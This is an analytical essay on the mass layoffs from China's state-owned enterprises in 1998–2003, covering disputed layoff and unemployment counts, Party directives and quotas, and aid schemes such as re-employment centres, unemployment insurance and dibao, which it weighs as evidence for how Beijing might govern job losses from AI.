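# China's mass layoffs of the 1990s as evidence for how Beijing would govern job losses from AI

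## The layoffs and the question they are used to answer

Between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, China's state-owned firms laid off tens of millions of urban workers, most of whom had expected to keep their jobs until they retired. *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (2004), from the Information Office of the State Council, gives the government's count for 1998 to 2003 as 28.18 million. Workers protested in many cities, but the Communist Party stayed in power and the economy kept growing. Analysts asking how Beijing (China's central leadership) would handle job losses from artificial intelligence therefore often start with these layoffs. They are the largest job shock in the country's recent past, and the party that ordered many of them now promotes AI.

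### The work unit and the iron rice bowl

State-owned enterprises (SOEs), which are firms owned by the central government or a local government, were the main urban employers in China until the mid-1990s. Broadman (1999), in *The Chinese State as Corporate Shareholder*, counted about 114,000 of them in industry alone. Local governments supervised all but two or three thousand of these, so the work of carrying out the centre's decisions about them fell mostly to cities and counties.

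SOE workers belonged to a work unit, or *danwei*, which supplied much more than wages. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk lists housing, medical care, pensions, childcare and entertainment, and describes people who were born in the unit's clinic, went to its schools and met their partners on dates it had organised. Lifelong employment in the unit also came with political supervision by the Party, according to a book review on the history site Not Even Past. Such a job was popularly called an "iron rice bowl". Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* explains that the rice bowl is the usual Chinese metaphor for a livelihood, and the iron stands for a job that lasts a lifetime. A worker laid off from an SOE could lose medical care, a pension and a social world as well as pay.

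By the mid-1990s many of these firms could no longer afford all this. Under the planned economy, officials had assigned them workers whether or not there was work to do, and reform had since exposed them to private, rural and foreign competitors. Broadman, an economist at the World Bank, found that about half of industrial SOEs were making net losses, up from a third a few years earlier, and that SOE profits had fallen from 6 percent of GDP to less than 1 percent. Factories making major industrial products ran at under 60 percent of capacity. In early 1996, according to the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, the combined losses of SOEs exceeded their combined profits for the first time.

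Keeping idle workers on the payroll also weakened the banks and left less credit for the non-state firms that were driving China's growth. By Broadman's figures, SOEs absorbed more than three-quarters of domestic bank credit, and official estimates put bad loans, largely to SOEs, at a fifth of the banks' portfolios. Some local governments were desperate to sell their SOEs. At a 1998 trade fair in Harbin, Heilongjiang province offered 1,078 small and medium-sized SOEs for sale, with 320,000 employees, and tried to give away some of the troubled ones.

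Most of the workers these firms let go were officially classed as *xiagang*, literally "stepping down from the post", rather than as unemployed. *Why We Cannot Count the Unemployed?*, by the political scientist Dorothy Solinger (2001), lists the official conditions for this status. The worker must have held a permanent state job from before 1986, when labour contracts came in, or a contract that had not yet run out. The firm must have let the worker go because of business trouble but kept the formal tie between them. And the worker must not have found another job. People who qualified could get a certificate and enter a re-employment service centre, which paid them an allowance and was the first step of the aid system known as the "three guarantees".

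Xiagang status gave laid-off workers a claim on their old employer. It also kept them out of the registered unemployment rate, which was officially only 4.3 percent at the end of 2003. Solinger thought that probably millions more had lost their jobs without meeting the conditions for xiagang status, so they did not receive the certificate and were not counted in the layoff figures.

### From hidden layoffs to open ones

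The layoffs started well before Beijing announced them. William Hurst recounts in *Xiagang* that by the end of the 1980s, several cities in the north-east, the old centre of heavy industry, were full of SOEs that were effectively bankrupt. Perhaps millions of people there had already lost their jobs and incomes, nearly all through informal arrangements that official reports concealed, because officials and managers did not want to call anyone in a socialist country unemployed. In the early 1990s the trouble spread inland to provinces such as Hubei and Sichuan. But SOEs in the coal provinces of north-central China were still adding workers until 1997, and rich local governments on the central coast, including Shanghai's, propped up their firms. Two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose estimates Solinger reproduces, put layoffs at three million in 1993, 8.9 million in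 1996 and 11.5 million in 1997.

The Party's public position changed in September 1997, when its General Secretary, Jiang Zemin, endorsed "cutting workers to increase efficiency" and "grasping the large while releasing the small" at the Fifteenth Congress. The second slogan meant that the state would keep big strategic firms and let local officials sell, merge or close many of the others. The South China Morning Post reported that Jiang warned layoffs would be hard to avoid, told workers to change their ideas about employment, and called on party secretaries at all levels to guard against unrest. Strikes and protests over redundancies and unpaid wages had already broken out in some north-eastern and inland cities, according to The Independent. In December Zhu Rongji, then a vice-premier and from March 1998 the premier, gave a starker order to cut staff. In May 1998 the Party and the State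 Council, China's cabinet, held a joint conference at which leaders repeated the demand for cuts and presented measures to soften them.

The main phase ran from 1998 to 2002. Hurst thinks it is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, to explain the layoffs of these years as market forces catching up with bad firms. Higher authorities gave firms quotas for the share of staff to lay off, and some managers dismissed people they needed just to meet the quotas. In the north-east, much of the apparent surge was old job losses that officials now admitted. Most of the verifiably new layoffs took place in healthier cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing. In smaller places, the slogan about releasing small firms often meant privatising them. Hurst used internal documents to follow one machine-tool plant in a Hubei county. By 2011 it was a commercial success, with 40 percent as many workers as in 1996.

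Job losses in the state sector slowed from about 2005 and almost stopped after the financial crisis of late 2008, when the government poured credit and investment into SOEs. There were also far fewer people left to dismiss, because more than 60 percent of state-sector jobs had already gone.

### Willingness, capacity and method

China's leaders want firms to use AI across the whole economy, but they also fear unemployment. Their AI Plus plan sets targets of 70 percent adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The share of Chinese industrial enterprises that say they use AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to figures from the research company IDC reported by Fortune (2026). Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, argues that this push will increasingly conflict with the leadership's fear of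 collective action and with an unspoken deal in which people tolerate one-party rule as long as their lives keep improving. If AI begins to destroy jobs in large numbers, would the leaders give priority to adoption or to protecting employment? The 1990s seem the obvious place to look for an answer.

People who look to the 1990s layoffs for clues about how Beijing would handle job losses from AI tend to treat three predictions as one. The first is whether today's leaders would choose, or knowingly allow, losses on that scale again. The second is whether the state could keep such losses from becoming a crisis it could not control. The third is which tools officials would use, such as allowances, retraining, policing or rules that make dismissal harder.

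A government may be able to withstand mass layoffs and still refuse to risk them, perhaps because its leaders remember how the last ones went. It may also be willing to risk them but overestimate its capacity, or have tools that no longer fit. Re-employment service centres sat inside state-owned enterprises and served people who had held state jobs for years. A private software company that stops hiring graduates has no such centre and no laid-off workers to send to one. The Party's survival is decent evidence that it could withstand mass layoffs under the conditions of the late 1990s, but much weaker evidence that it would be willing to risk them again, since it would have survived even if the experience had frightened its leaders.

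For years, Sheehan writes, Chinese officials seemed relaxed about AI and jobs. Sheehan's best explanation is that decades of upheaval, including the SOE layoffs, had taught them that displacement mostly sorts itself out as long as the economy keeps growing. On this account, a belief about capacity had made them more willing to accept job losses. That attitude did not last. Sheehan twice asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks, and AI's effect on jobs rose from sixth place in early 2024 to second in early 2026. The sample is tiny, and Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific. Still, the history of the 1990s was the same in both years, so something else must have changed the specialists' rankings.

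### How one case can count as evidence

China has had only one episode of this kind and size, so researchers can't average over many. Social scientists in this position use process tracing, which Bennett (2014) describes as a methodical search inside one case for evidence that can test rival explanations of what happened. The method relies on the rule that evidence favours a hypothesis over its rival only if the evidence is more probable under that hypothesis. The larger the ratio of the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), an essay by a critic of the rule, traces it to the philosopher Ian Hacking.

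One hypothesis about the layoffs is that Beijing tolerates job loss. Another is that Beijing accepted job loss once, because the alternative looked worse. As worded, both could be true, but the rule applies only to hypotheses that exclude each other, as Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* points out. "Tolerance" will therefore mean that leaders will accept mass layoffs for an ordinary gain in efficiency or growth, and "last resort" will mean that they will accept them only to escape something they fear more.

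Half the SOEs were losing money and the banks were full of bad loans, so both hypotheses predict large cuts, and the layoffs alone hardly help to choose between them. China put off the hard work of restructuring SOEs until the mid-1990s, as Giles (2008) notes, and officials spent years hiding the layoffs that did occur. Leaders who cared little about job loss would have had less reason to wait or to hide, so the delay and the concealment fit the last-resort hypothesis better, although ideological resistance inside the Party could account for some of both. The quotas are evidence against that hypothesis, because one would not expect leaders who cut jobs only under duress to order healthy firms in Shanghai to dismiss workers they needed.

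Suppose, with made-up numbers, that mass layoffs had a probability of 0.9 under tolerance and 0.8 under last resort, the delay and concealment 0.2 and 0.6, and the quotas 0.6 and 0.3. The ratios are then 1.125, one-third and 2, and their product is 0.75. (Multiplying them is valid only if each probability already takes the earlier facts into account.) A person who began by giving tolerance a 50% chance would end at about 43%, a small change. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and a reader who thinks the quotas are stronger evidence would end up favoring tolerance. But the size of the layoffs, the fact that people cite most, barely affects the result in this example because its ratio is close to 1.

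The rule can only rank hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Another hypothesis, that the leaders began the layoffs with no idea how many people would lose their jobs, looks unlikely. According to *Redundancies in Chinese State Enterprises*, the State Commission for Economic Restructuring predicted in May 1997, four months before the Congress, that 15 to 20 million surplus state workers would lose their jobs by 2000. It estimated the total surplus at 54 million, close to half the SOE workforce.

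In *Poverty and Pacification* (2022), an interview in Made in China Journal, Solinger argues that China's coming entry into the World Trade Organization drove its rulers to order weaker enterprises to dismiss tens of millions of workers. If so, the pressure was real, but the leaders had helped to create it by negotiating for some 15 years to join.

AI could put their successors in a similar position. The Asterisk essay says Chinese policymakers refuse to slow development because of an old maxim, "those who fall behind get beaten". If today's leaders see a lag behind the United States in AI as that kind of danger, both the last-resort and tolerance hypotheses predict that they will accept heavy job losses. The hypotheses make different predictions when delay would do little harm to national strength. If taxi drivers grow angry about robotaxis, for example, leaders who treat job loss as a last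 resort would hold the vehicles back, while leaders who tolerate it would let them run.

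## How many people lost their jobs: official counts and household surveys

Nobody knows exactly how many people the layoffs put out of work. Published totals run from about 25 million to 46 million, largely because the people who produced them counted different things. The government's total of 28.18 million is towards the low end. *China's Labor Market Performance and Challenges* (Brooks and Tao, 2003), an International Monetary Fund working paper, gives a lower figure for a shorter period. *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China* (Feng, Hu and Moffitt, 2015) reproduces official figures by region and quotes an estimate by the economists John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai. The highest total comes from the Chinese economist Hu Angang, whom *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat* (Solinger, 2002) cites as an unofficial voice.

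| Total | Period | Jobs covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 million | 1998–2001 | SOEs and urban collectives | Brooks and Tao |
| 28.18 million | 1998–2003 | SOEs | Information Office of the State Council |
| 28.6 million | 1995–2002 | State sector, six regions added together | Feng and colleagues |
| At least 30 million | By the end of 1998 | All laid-off workers, some of them out of work for years | Hurst |
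| 34 million | 1995–2001 | State sector | Giles, Park and Cai, quoted by Feng and colleagues |
| Up to 46 million | Late 1990s | A third of existing jobs | Hu Angang, cited by Solinger |

The government's figure leaves out urban collectives, which workers owned in theory but officials often ran much like state firms. Collectives accounted for 29 percent of laid-off workers in 1998 and SOEs for 68 percent, according to yearbook statistics in *Labour Market Insecurities in China* (Gu 2003), a paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO). If those proportions held for the whole period, adding the collectives would raise the government's total to about 40 million.

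The two official counts almost certainly define a layoff differently. The regional figures start in 1995, three years before the government's count, yet they add up to almost the same total. If both used the same definition, firms would have laid off about as many people from 1995 through 1997 as in 2003 alone. That is hard to believe, since Gu's table shows 12.74 million laid-off state workers at the end of 1997.

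Another way to estimate job losses is from the fall in SOE employment. According to Brooks and Tao, it fell by nearly 37 million, from 76.4 million in 1995 to 39.5 million in 2001. But that total includes workers who retired, as well as workers who kept their jobs but were counted in a different category after their SOEs reorganised as shareholding companies or joint ventures.

Hurst's total of at least thirty million job losses includes both new layoffs and older losses in the north-east, some a decade old, that officials had only just admitted, so it doesn't show how fast the cuts came.

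The official regional figures don't support Hurst's other claim, that places like Shanghai and Nanjing had more of the layoffs than north-eastern cities did. They show 7.3 million layoffs in the three north-eastern provinces and 5.3 million in the seven eastern ones, which include Shanghai and Nanjing. Hurst may still be right that most of the new losses happened in healthier cities, because the north-eastern figure probably includes many old losses.

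The counts are also confusing because they mix up the people who lost their jobs during a year with those still out of work at the end of it. In March 2000 the labour minister put the number of laid-off workers in 1999 at 11.74 million. On the same day Xinhua, the state news agency, put it at 6.5 million. An official journal added the 11.74 million to 12.54 million for 1998, for a two-year total of 24.28 million, but explained that only 5.62 million people were newly laid off in 1998 and 5.64 million in 1999. Solinger, who collected these statements, found the journal's explanation puzzling. The figures are consistent if 6.1 million people were already laid off when 1999 began, 5.64 million joined them, and about 5.2 million had found work or left the rolls by December. On that reading, the journal's total counted millions of people twice.

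### Why the registered rate hardly moved

The official unemployment rate barely reflected the layoffs. *Labor Market Reform and Employment Restructuring in China* (Lu 2019) shows that it stood at 3.1 percent every year from 1997 to 2000, then rose to 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3 percent over the next three years. Statisticians calculated the rate from the number of people registered as unemployed at local labour offices, and the rules excluded most people who had lost state jobs.

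According to Solinger, officials called workers "unemployed" only if their firms had gone bankrupt, because those workers no longer had a post. Xiagang workers did not qualify because they were still formally tied to theirs. Neither did workers at the many factories that had stopped production and stopped paying wages without formally going bankrupt. Officials often refused to let desperate firms go bankrupt, because their workers would then have become eligible for unemployment insurance that the firms had no money to fund. Migrants from the countryside did not count either, because they lacked an urban *hukou*, the household registration that gives a person access to a city's services.

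Workers had reason to stay off the unemployment register. Gu argues that most of them refused to cut ties with their employers because they feared losing their pensions and health care.

Solinger's *Why We Cannot Count the Unemployed?* disputes more than the registered unemployment rate. It draws on Chinese journals and on about six dozen interviews with officials and laid-off workers in Wuhan, an industrial city on the Yangtze, between 1998 and 2000. Firms and officials had many terms for people who had left work but appeared in neither the xiagang nor the unemployment figures. Some were on "long holidays". Others had an arrangement called "neither looks for the other", under which the worker earned a living elsewhere and the firm kept a place open. Still others had "retired". In one Chinese study of 2,827 such retirees, half were between 39 and 48, and a few were under 28.

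A Wuhan taxi driver told Solinger that he paid his old firm 150 yuan a month to hold his place. He would have preferred to be classed as xiagang, but the firm refused because it would then have owed him an allowance.

The reporting system also rewarded both overreporting and underreporting. Some local governments exaggerated their layoffs to get larger subsidies, while firms that could not afford their share of the allowances had an incentive not to report laid-off workers. Officials in Wuhan counted re-employment by the number of positions filled, so a person who held three short jobs in a year could be counted three times. Solinger concluded that no one, "certainly not the central government", knew how many state workers had lost their posts, and declined to estimate the number.

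Many researchers tried to correct the official rate by adding xiagang workers to the registered unemployed. Gu's calculation gives 8.9 percent for 1997 and about 7 percent for both 1998 and 1999. But this method overstates unemployment. Brooks and Tao cite a 1999 survey of 6,500 xiagang workers in which about 60 percent of those still registered as laid off were working informally. Under the ILO's definition, anyone who works even an hour a week is not unemployed, so these workers did not belong in the unemployment rate, even though they had lost secure jobs and might have been much poorer as a result.

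### What households reported

Household surveys avoid some of these problems because interviewers ask people whether they have work, without going through firms or labour offices. The surveys measure how many people are out of work at a given time, which is narrower than the layoff totals. Someone who lost a state job in 1997 and was driving a taxi by 1999 would not be counted as unemployed in 1999.

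In *What is China's True Unemployment Rate?* (2005), Giles, Park and Zhang used their own survey of five large cities (Fuzhou, Shanghai, Shenyang, Wuhan and Xi'an). They found that 14.0 percent of the cities' permanent residents in the labour force were unemployed in 2002 by an internationally comparable definition, while the official national rate was 4.0 percent.

Because the survey covered only five big cities, the researchers combined it with the 2000 census to estimate national rates. For permanent urban residents, unemployment rose from 6.1 percent in January 1996 to 11.1 percent in September 2002. With migrants and other temporary residents included, it rose from 4.0 to 7.3 percent. These rates are lower because most migrants came to the cities to work and could go home if they found nothing.

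Feng and colleagues used a much longer record, the Urban Household Survey, which the National Bureau of Statistics has run since the 1980s. They obtained the data for every province from 1988 to 2009. The yearly sample was around 35,000 people at first and more than 90,000 from 2002. Interviewers put each person in one of fifteen categories, such as employee of a state unit, retired, housekeeping, or out of work and looking for a job. Feng and colleagues grouped these into employed, unemployed and outside the labour force. They included only men aged 16 to 60 and women aged 16 to 55 who had a local urban hukou. The raw sample contained too many older and better-educated people, so they reweighted it with census data.

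By this measure, Feng and colleagues found that unemployment averaged 3.9 percent from 1988 to 1995, then rose by about a percentage point a year, and averaged 10.9 percent from 2002 to 2009, when the official average was 4.2 percent. Feng, Hu and Moffitt revised the two averages to 3.7 and 9.5 percent in a 2017 journal version. They also estimated that unemployment among all urban residents, including migrants, was between 5 and 7 percent after 2000.

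These estimates have two weaknesses. The interviewers did not ask what people had done to look for work, and some may have recorded xiagang workers as employed because they still had a nominal employer. To test the effect of this possible recording error, Feng and colleagues counted as unemployed every SOE worker aged 35 or over who had no wage income. This raised the average unemployment rate for 1995 to 2002 from 6.6 to 7.2 percent and made almost no difference in other years. The two research teams used different data but found similar increases in the unemployment rate between 1995 and 2001, of 4.5 and 4.7 percentage points.

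Unemployment rates leave out people who have given up looking for work. Participation, the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one, averaged 83.1 percent from 1988 to 1995 and 73.9 percent from 2002 to 2009. Multiplying participation by the share of participants who had jobs gives the proportion of working-age urban residents in work, which fell from roughly 80 percent to 66 percent between those periods. That 14-point fall is twice the rise in the unemployment rate. Some of the fall in employment was due to more people studying, since universities took in about five times as many students in 2006 as in 1998, and students are not in the labour force.

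The average also hides very large differences between groups, as these unemployment rates from Feng and colleagues show.

| Group | 1988–1995 | 1995–2002 | 2002–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40, no college | 5.9% | 11.4% | 18.3% |
| Men under 40, no college | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| Women 40 and over, no college | 0.5% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Men 40 and over, no college | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
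| Men 40 and over, college | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| North-east, all groups | 3.6% | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| South-west, all groups | 5.6% | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| East, all groups | 2.8% | 4.8% | 9.0% |

The high rates for younger people are surprising, because the layoffs themselves fell mostly on the middle-aged. In Gu's figures for 1998, two-thirds of laid-off workers were over 35, and 57 percent had no more than a junior middle school education. Giles, Park and Cai (2006), in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, found that job losses in the five cities hit older workers and women particularly hard. Feng and colleagues attribute the high rates among the young to when they entered the labour market. A school-leaver in 1999 could easily fail to get a state job, but would not appear in any count of layoffs because they had never held one.

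Unemployment among women over 40 without a degree rose from almost zero before the layoffs to about 10 percent after them, nearly double the rate for comparable men. The official layoff statistics barely reflect this gap, since women made up 45 percent of the laid-off workers they counted in 1998. Earlier trade union surveys of some localities had found shares of 56 to 60 percent.

The north-east had by far the heaviest layoffs for its size. Its 7.3 million layoffs equalled 42 percent of its state employment in 1995, compared with 19 to 27 percent in other regions. Feng and colleagues describe the 42 percent as a share of SOE jobs, but the regional figures behind it imply a national base of about 112 million, which matches all state employment, including schools and government offices. The share of north-eastern SOE jobs that disappeared was therefore probably above 42 percent.

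### Scaling the total to today's workforce

The Information Office of the State Council put urban employment in 2003 at 256.39 million, so the 28.18 million layoffs it reported were equal to about 11 percent of the urban workforce. If urban employment today is roughly 470 million, layoffs on the same scale would affect about 52 million people.

That figure depends heavily on the starting count. Dividing Giles, Park and Cai's count of 34 million by the 190.4 million people in urban employment in 1995 gives 18 percent. The same share of urban employment today would be about 84 million people. Both calculations are reasonable, but their results differ by more than 30 million jobs.

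Neither figure is a forecast of job losses from AI. The government's 28 million layoffs were spread over six years, so the yearly loss was under 2 percent of urban jobs. They also came from one part of the economy, where the state both employed the workers and set the policy, while AI could affect private firms that Beijing does not own. And urban employment kept growing, from 190 million in 1995 to 239 million in 2001, mostly through private and informal work. Scaling up the layoffs without the new jobs implies a net loss of urban jobs, which did not happen in the 1990s. It also leaves out people whom firms never hire, who could be a large part of the losses from AI.

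The flat registered unemployment rate is weak evidence of a cover-up, because narrow rules and workers' fears for their pensions would have kept it low even if nobody had meant to deceive. Solinger suspects a mixture of design and accident. Better evidence of concealment is that the National Bureau of Statistics ran a quarterly labour survey of almost a million people but did not publish the number of unemployed it found. Brooks and Tao had to work it out by subtracting employment from the labour force. The government also ran the Urban Household Survey, so officials could have calculated a rate of around 11 percent for 2002. But even deliberate concealment would be weak evidence of what the leaders wanted. Leaders who dreaded unemployment would have wanted to keep that rate quiet, but so might leaders who were quite willing to cut jobs and only wanted to avoid trouble.

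## Party decisions, budgets and programmes for laid-off workers

The Party ordered some of these layoffs. Jiang Zemin's report to the Fifteenth Congress (official translation in *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II*, 2012) listed downsizing among the things firms ought to do, along with mergers, bankruptcies and projects to find people new work. Jiang conceded that layoffs would cause "temporary difficulties for a portion of the workforce" but argued that they served the working class in the long run. He also set the end of the century as the deadline for most of the big SOEs to have a modern corporate structure and much better results. The Independent described Jiang as the first Chinese Communist leader to urge factories to cut staff for efficiency.

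The title of Zhu Rongji's December 1997 directive, which begins "Resolutely and Unswervingly" in Hurst's full translation, repeated most of that list. Leaders repeated the demand for cuts at the joint conference of May 1998, which was officially about the livelihoods and re-employment of laid-off SOE workers. They had promised aid from the start, often in the same speeches in which they demanded layoffs.

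Below the top leadership, the demand became numerical targets. Hurst found quotas for individual firms, and whole industries had targets too. WSWS (1998), a socialist news site hostile to the reforms, reported that the railways planned to cut another 1.1 million jobs by 2000 and the textile industry 1.2 million. Zhu also wanted to abolish 11 of the 40 ministries and up to half of the eight million civil-service jobs. Ministries have no competitors and cannot go bankrupt, so at least that plan was a political choice. The effect of the quotas for firms is harder to judge, because Hurst does not say how many layoffs they caused.

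Jiang described a limit to reform in August 1999, when he told officials and managers from the north-east and north China to match its intensity to "society's tolerance for change". The central authorities had already decided to raise living allowances and unemployment benefits for laid-off workers, and Jiang promised central treasury money for old industrial bases and poorer regions. He approved the published text years later, so it may be tidier than what he said at the time. Still, it suggests that leaders thought they could adjust the pace of layoffs.

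### Where losses explain the cuts better

A rival interpretation is that the leaders had little choice. According to *Labour Market Aspects of State Enterprise Reform in China*, an OECD working paper, fear of unrest had kept restructuring gradual until the cost of supporting loss-making state-owned enterprises forced the government to speed up.

Much of the country fits that account. In the north-east, heavy industry made goods for which there was little demand in a consumer market, and some oil and coal deposits were running out. Hurst found that SOEs along the upper and middle Yangtze were trying to compete with private and foreign firms while using antiquated equipment in places that planners had chosen for national security rather than business. Many SOEs in these regions would have shed workers whatever Jiang said in 1997. Orders explain more of the layoffs on the central coast, where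 local governments had been rich enough to prevent most of them.

Nationally, 67 percent of all laid-off workers at the end of 1998 came from firms that were losing money, according to a Chinese labour journal cited by Solinger. About half of industrial SOEs were making losses at the time, so losses clearly mattered. But a third of the laid-off workers came from firms that were not losing money, so bankruptcy was not the only cause of layoffs. That third does not measure how many layoffs were ordered, since a loss-making firm could also have received a quota and a profitable one could have cut jobs by its own choice.

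The two readings often describe the same layoffs. Textile mills were losing money, which gave the Party a reason to act, and the Central Committee then chose textiles as the industry to turn around first. Jiang reported that within 18 months the industry had cut spindles, staff and losses, and in June 1999 it made a profit. Brookings' *Zhu Rongji's Promise* puts the fall in state employment at 34 million jobs in Zhu's first four years as premier, and attributes many of the cuts to the sale of tens of thousands of small and medium-sized companies. Some workers at those companies presumably kept their jobs under new owners.

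### One worker's path through the three guarantees

The government began building an aid programme before the 1997 Congress. It tried out a "Re-employment Project" in 30 cities in 1994 and extended it nationwide the following year. Shanghai then developed the re-employment service centre, which took charge of laid-off workers for up to three years. A notice translated by the law firm Lehman, Lee & Xu instructed officials elsewhere to study Shanghai's centres and adapt the idea to local conditions. From 1998 the centres were the first of the three guarantees, followed by unemployment insurance and then dibao, the means-tested minimum income.

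Workers laid off from a textile mill in Wuhan in 1998 could sign a contract with a centre if they had a certificate of xiagang (laid-off) status. The centre would pay them a monthly allowance and cover their pension, medical and unemployment insurance premiums. Wuhan's standard allowance in autumn 2000 was 280 yuan. According to the employment white paper from the Information Office of the State Council, each worker was also due one job consultation, three offers of information about vacancies and one free training opportunity.

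If she still had no job in 2001, her tie to the mill would end and she would move to unemployment insurance. The State Council Information Office's *China's Social Security and Its Policy* (2004) sets out the rules. Employers paid 2 percent of their wage bill into the fund and workers paid 1 percent of their wages. Benefits lasted up to 12 months for someone with one to five years of premiums, 18 months for five to ten years, and 24 months for more than ten. Each province set its own benefit level, below the local minimum wage but above dibao. The centre allowance was supposed to be a little higher than the insurance benefit. In Wuhan, where the dibao line was 195 yuan a month in 2000, she could therefore expect between 195 and 280 yuan.

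By 2003 her insurance would have run out, and dibao would depend on her whole household's income. If her husband earned 450 yuan a month and they had one child, their income per head would be 150 yuan, which is 45 yuan below the line. Dibao would pay that 45-yuan gap for each of the three, or 135 yuan a month. If he earned 600 yuan, the family would get nothing.

At 2000 rates, she could on paper collect about 10,000 yuan over three years at the centre and between 4,700 and 6,700 yuan over two years on insurance. A graduate who had never found a job could not claim insurance, because it required at least a year of premiums. That gap would matter if firms responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

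In practice, workers dropped out of the sequence at every stage. One woman Solinger interviewed lost her job in 1995 and waited three years for her certificate. A former shoe-factory worker had signed a contract with a centre 18 months before his interview and had since "received no money, got no training, no placement, heard nothing". Many local governments could not afford their share of the cost and limited how many people could enter the centres. Some firms were therefore under orders to lay off workers in places where officials rationed aid to those workers.

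Ge (1999), who worked at the State Council's think tank, the Development Research Center, explains in *Proper Reallocation of the Laid-off SOE Employees* that workers had their own reasons to stay away from the centres. Those who entered one had to give up their tie to the firm within about three years, and many kept that tie for their pensions and health care. Yang (1999), in *Facing Unemployment*, thought the tie was worth very little because most laid-off workers had only a slim chance of getting their old jobs back. But the firm might also owe them back wages or medical expenses, so it was rational to keep the tie.

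In 1999 the unemployment insurance fund paid out 8.87 billion yuan and finished the year with a surplus of 2.32 billion. Solinger attributes the surplus mainly to the narrow definition of unemployment, which left most laid-off workers unable to claim. A State Planning Commission survey at the end of 1999 found that only 18 percent of households with a working head were taking part in the scheme. Among people out of work in four major cities, the share was under 3 percent.

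Dibao's coverage was even more limited at first, and in the late 1990s most of the people who needed it did not get it. By mid-1998, 275 cities had set up a scheme and just over two million people were receiving money, but Solinger estimates that nearly 20 million urban residents were destitute that year. In Wuhan, 0.5 percent of the non-agricultural population was on dibao in September 2000. A 1999 study of 13 cities found that an average of 7.5 percent of people lived in households poor enough to count as in special difficulty. Hurst describes dibao as a more universal kind of relief, part of a new welfare system that was less generous than the old one but less closely tied to the work unit.

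### Retirement, severance, tax breaks and public posts

Many workers never entered a centre because they retired early. Giles found that a large share of those who left the state sector either retired early or left the labour force altogether. The normal retirement age was 60 for men, 55 for women in official and managerial grades and 50 for other women, but firms let people retire much younger. Early retirement moved some of the cost from the firm to the pension system, and it could suit the worker too. The average enterprise pension was 621 yuan a month in 2003, more than twice the allowance at Wuhan's centres in 2000, although someone who retired at 42 probably received less.

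Severance pay was meant to settle a worker's claims for good, and it caused bitter arguments. Ge presents the workers' case with some sympathy. Under the planned economy, the state had kept wages low and, in effect, deducted the cost of pensions and health care in advance. On this view, the benefits were deferred pay that workers had already earned, and the state had used some of the deductions to build up its own assets. Most local governments had no established way to compensate people for that.

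There was no national standard for severance pay. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour-rights group, reports that 2,400 workers at a machine factory in Inner Mongolia got between 6,000 and 12,000 yuan each, while oil workers at China Petrochemical got around 100,000. It also cites a survey of 11 cities in which most workers received a package worth about three years' salary. But they usually had to pay their own pension and insurance contributions out of it, and it was not unusual for workers at the weakest firms to get nothing. There was no clear formula until the 2007 Labour Contract Law set severance at one month's pay for each year of service.

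Local governments also used the sale of SOEs to protect jobs. They made buyers sign contracts about what would happen to employees, and gave discounts to those who promised to redeploy more workers. In extreme cases they gave the firm away. Buyers complained that the discounts were too small, while workers suspected that officials were selling state property cheaply to their friends.

Tax breaks were supposed to bring laid-off workers into private business, but the early versions were badly designed. In Anhui province, the official trade union pointed out that a firm qualified for income tax relief only if laid-off workers made up more than 60 percent of its workforce. The union thought that no such firm could break even, so it would have no profit to tax. Self-employed workers were exempt from tax on monthly sales of up to 400 yuan, which would bring in about 50 yuan of profit. Laid-off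 workers trading in Wuhan's meat markets had never heard that they were exempt from fees.

Some employers exploited the incentives by hiring laid-off workers, taking the tax break and dismissing them within a few months. Wuhan's textile trade had entrusted 10,000 laid-off workers to a single centre, and by June 1998 about 400 of them had new jobs. None of the 100 employers involved had signed a formal contract or taken on the workers' social insurance, and 44 percent of those placed soon lost their new jobs for reasons unrelated to their work.

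Beijing introduced a better package in September 2002, at a national conference on re-employment. Han's *Employment challenge and Policies response in China* lists small loans, tax cuts, subsidies for social insurance and jobs in public welfare programmes. Jiang told the conference that finding work for laid-off people was crucial to the country's stability, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. Laid-off people who started a business could get a government-backed loan and three years free of taxes and charges. Some small firms could get tax relief if laid-off people made up 30 percent of a year's recruits, a much easier test than the one in Anhui. These changes came at the end of the main phase of layoffs, so they are poor evidence of how the state kept control in 1998.

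Public posts were mainly for men over 50 and women over 40, whom private employers rarely wanted. The government subsidised these posts, many of them in neighbourhood services, and paid towards the workers' social insurance. In 2003, 4.4 million laid-off people found work, of whom 1.2 million were in these age groups. The 1.2 million includes people hired by ordinary employers, so it overstates how many took public posts.

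The university expansion that began in 1999 delayed some young people's entry into the labour force. More than eight million people a year were joining it, by Han's figures, and unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds was 12.9 percent in 1999. Students who stayed in education for another three or four years would not compete with laid-off workers during that time, though they would need jobs when they graduated. It is unclear whether leaders expanded universities to reduce this competition. China was short of skilled workers, and even in 2003 only 6.6 percent of people over 16 had a junior college education or better, so there would have been a good case for more places without the layoffs.

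### What the government spent

The central budget set aside 73.1 billion yuan from 1998 to 2003 for the basic living costs and re-employment of laid-off SOE workers. That is about 2,600 yuan over six years for each of the 28.18 million people in the official count. Urban disposable income averaged 8,472 yuan a head in 2003, so each worker's share was less than four months of that income. It would have paid the allowance from Wuhan's re-employment centres for about nine months.

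Both comparisons are approximate. Disposable income per head is averaged over everyone in a household, including children, so a worker's lost wage could be much larger. But 2003 was the last and richest year of the period, and 2,600 yuan bought more in 1998. Some workers also needed less than three years of support, and anyone who found a job after six months had no claim to the rest.

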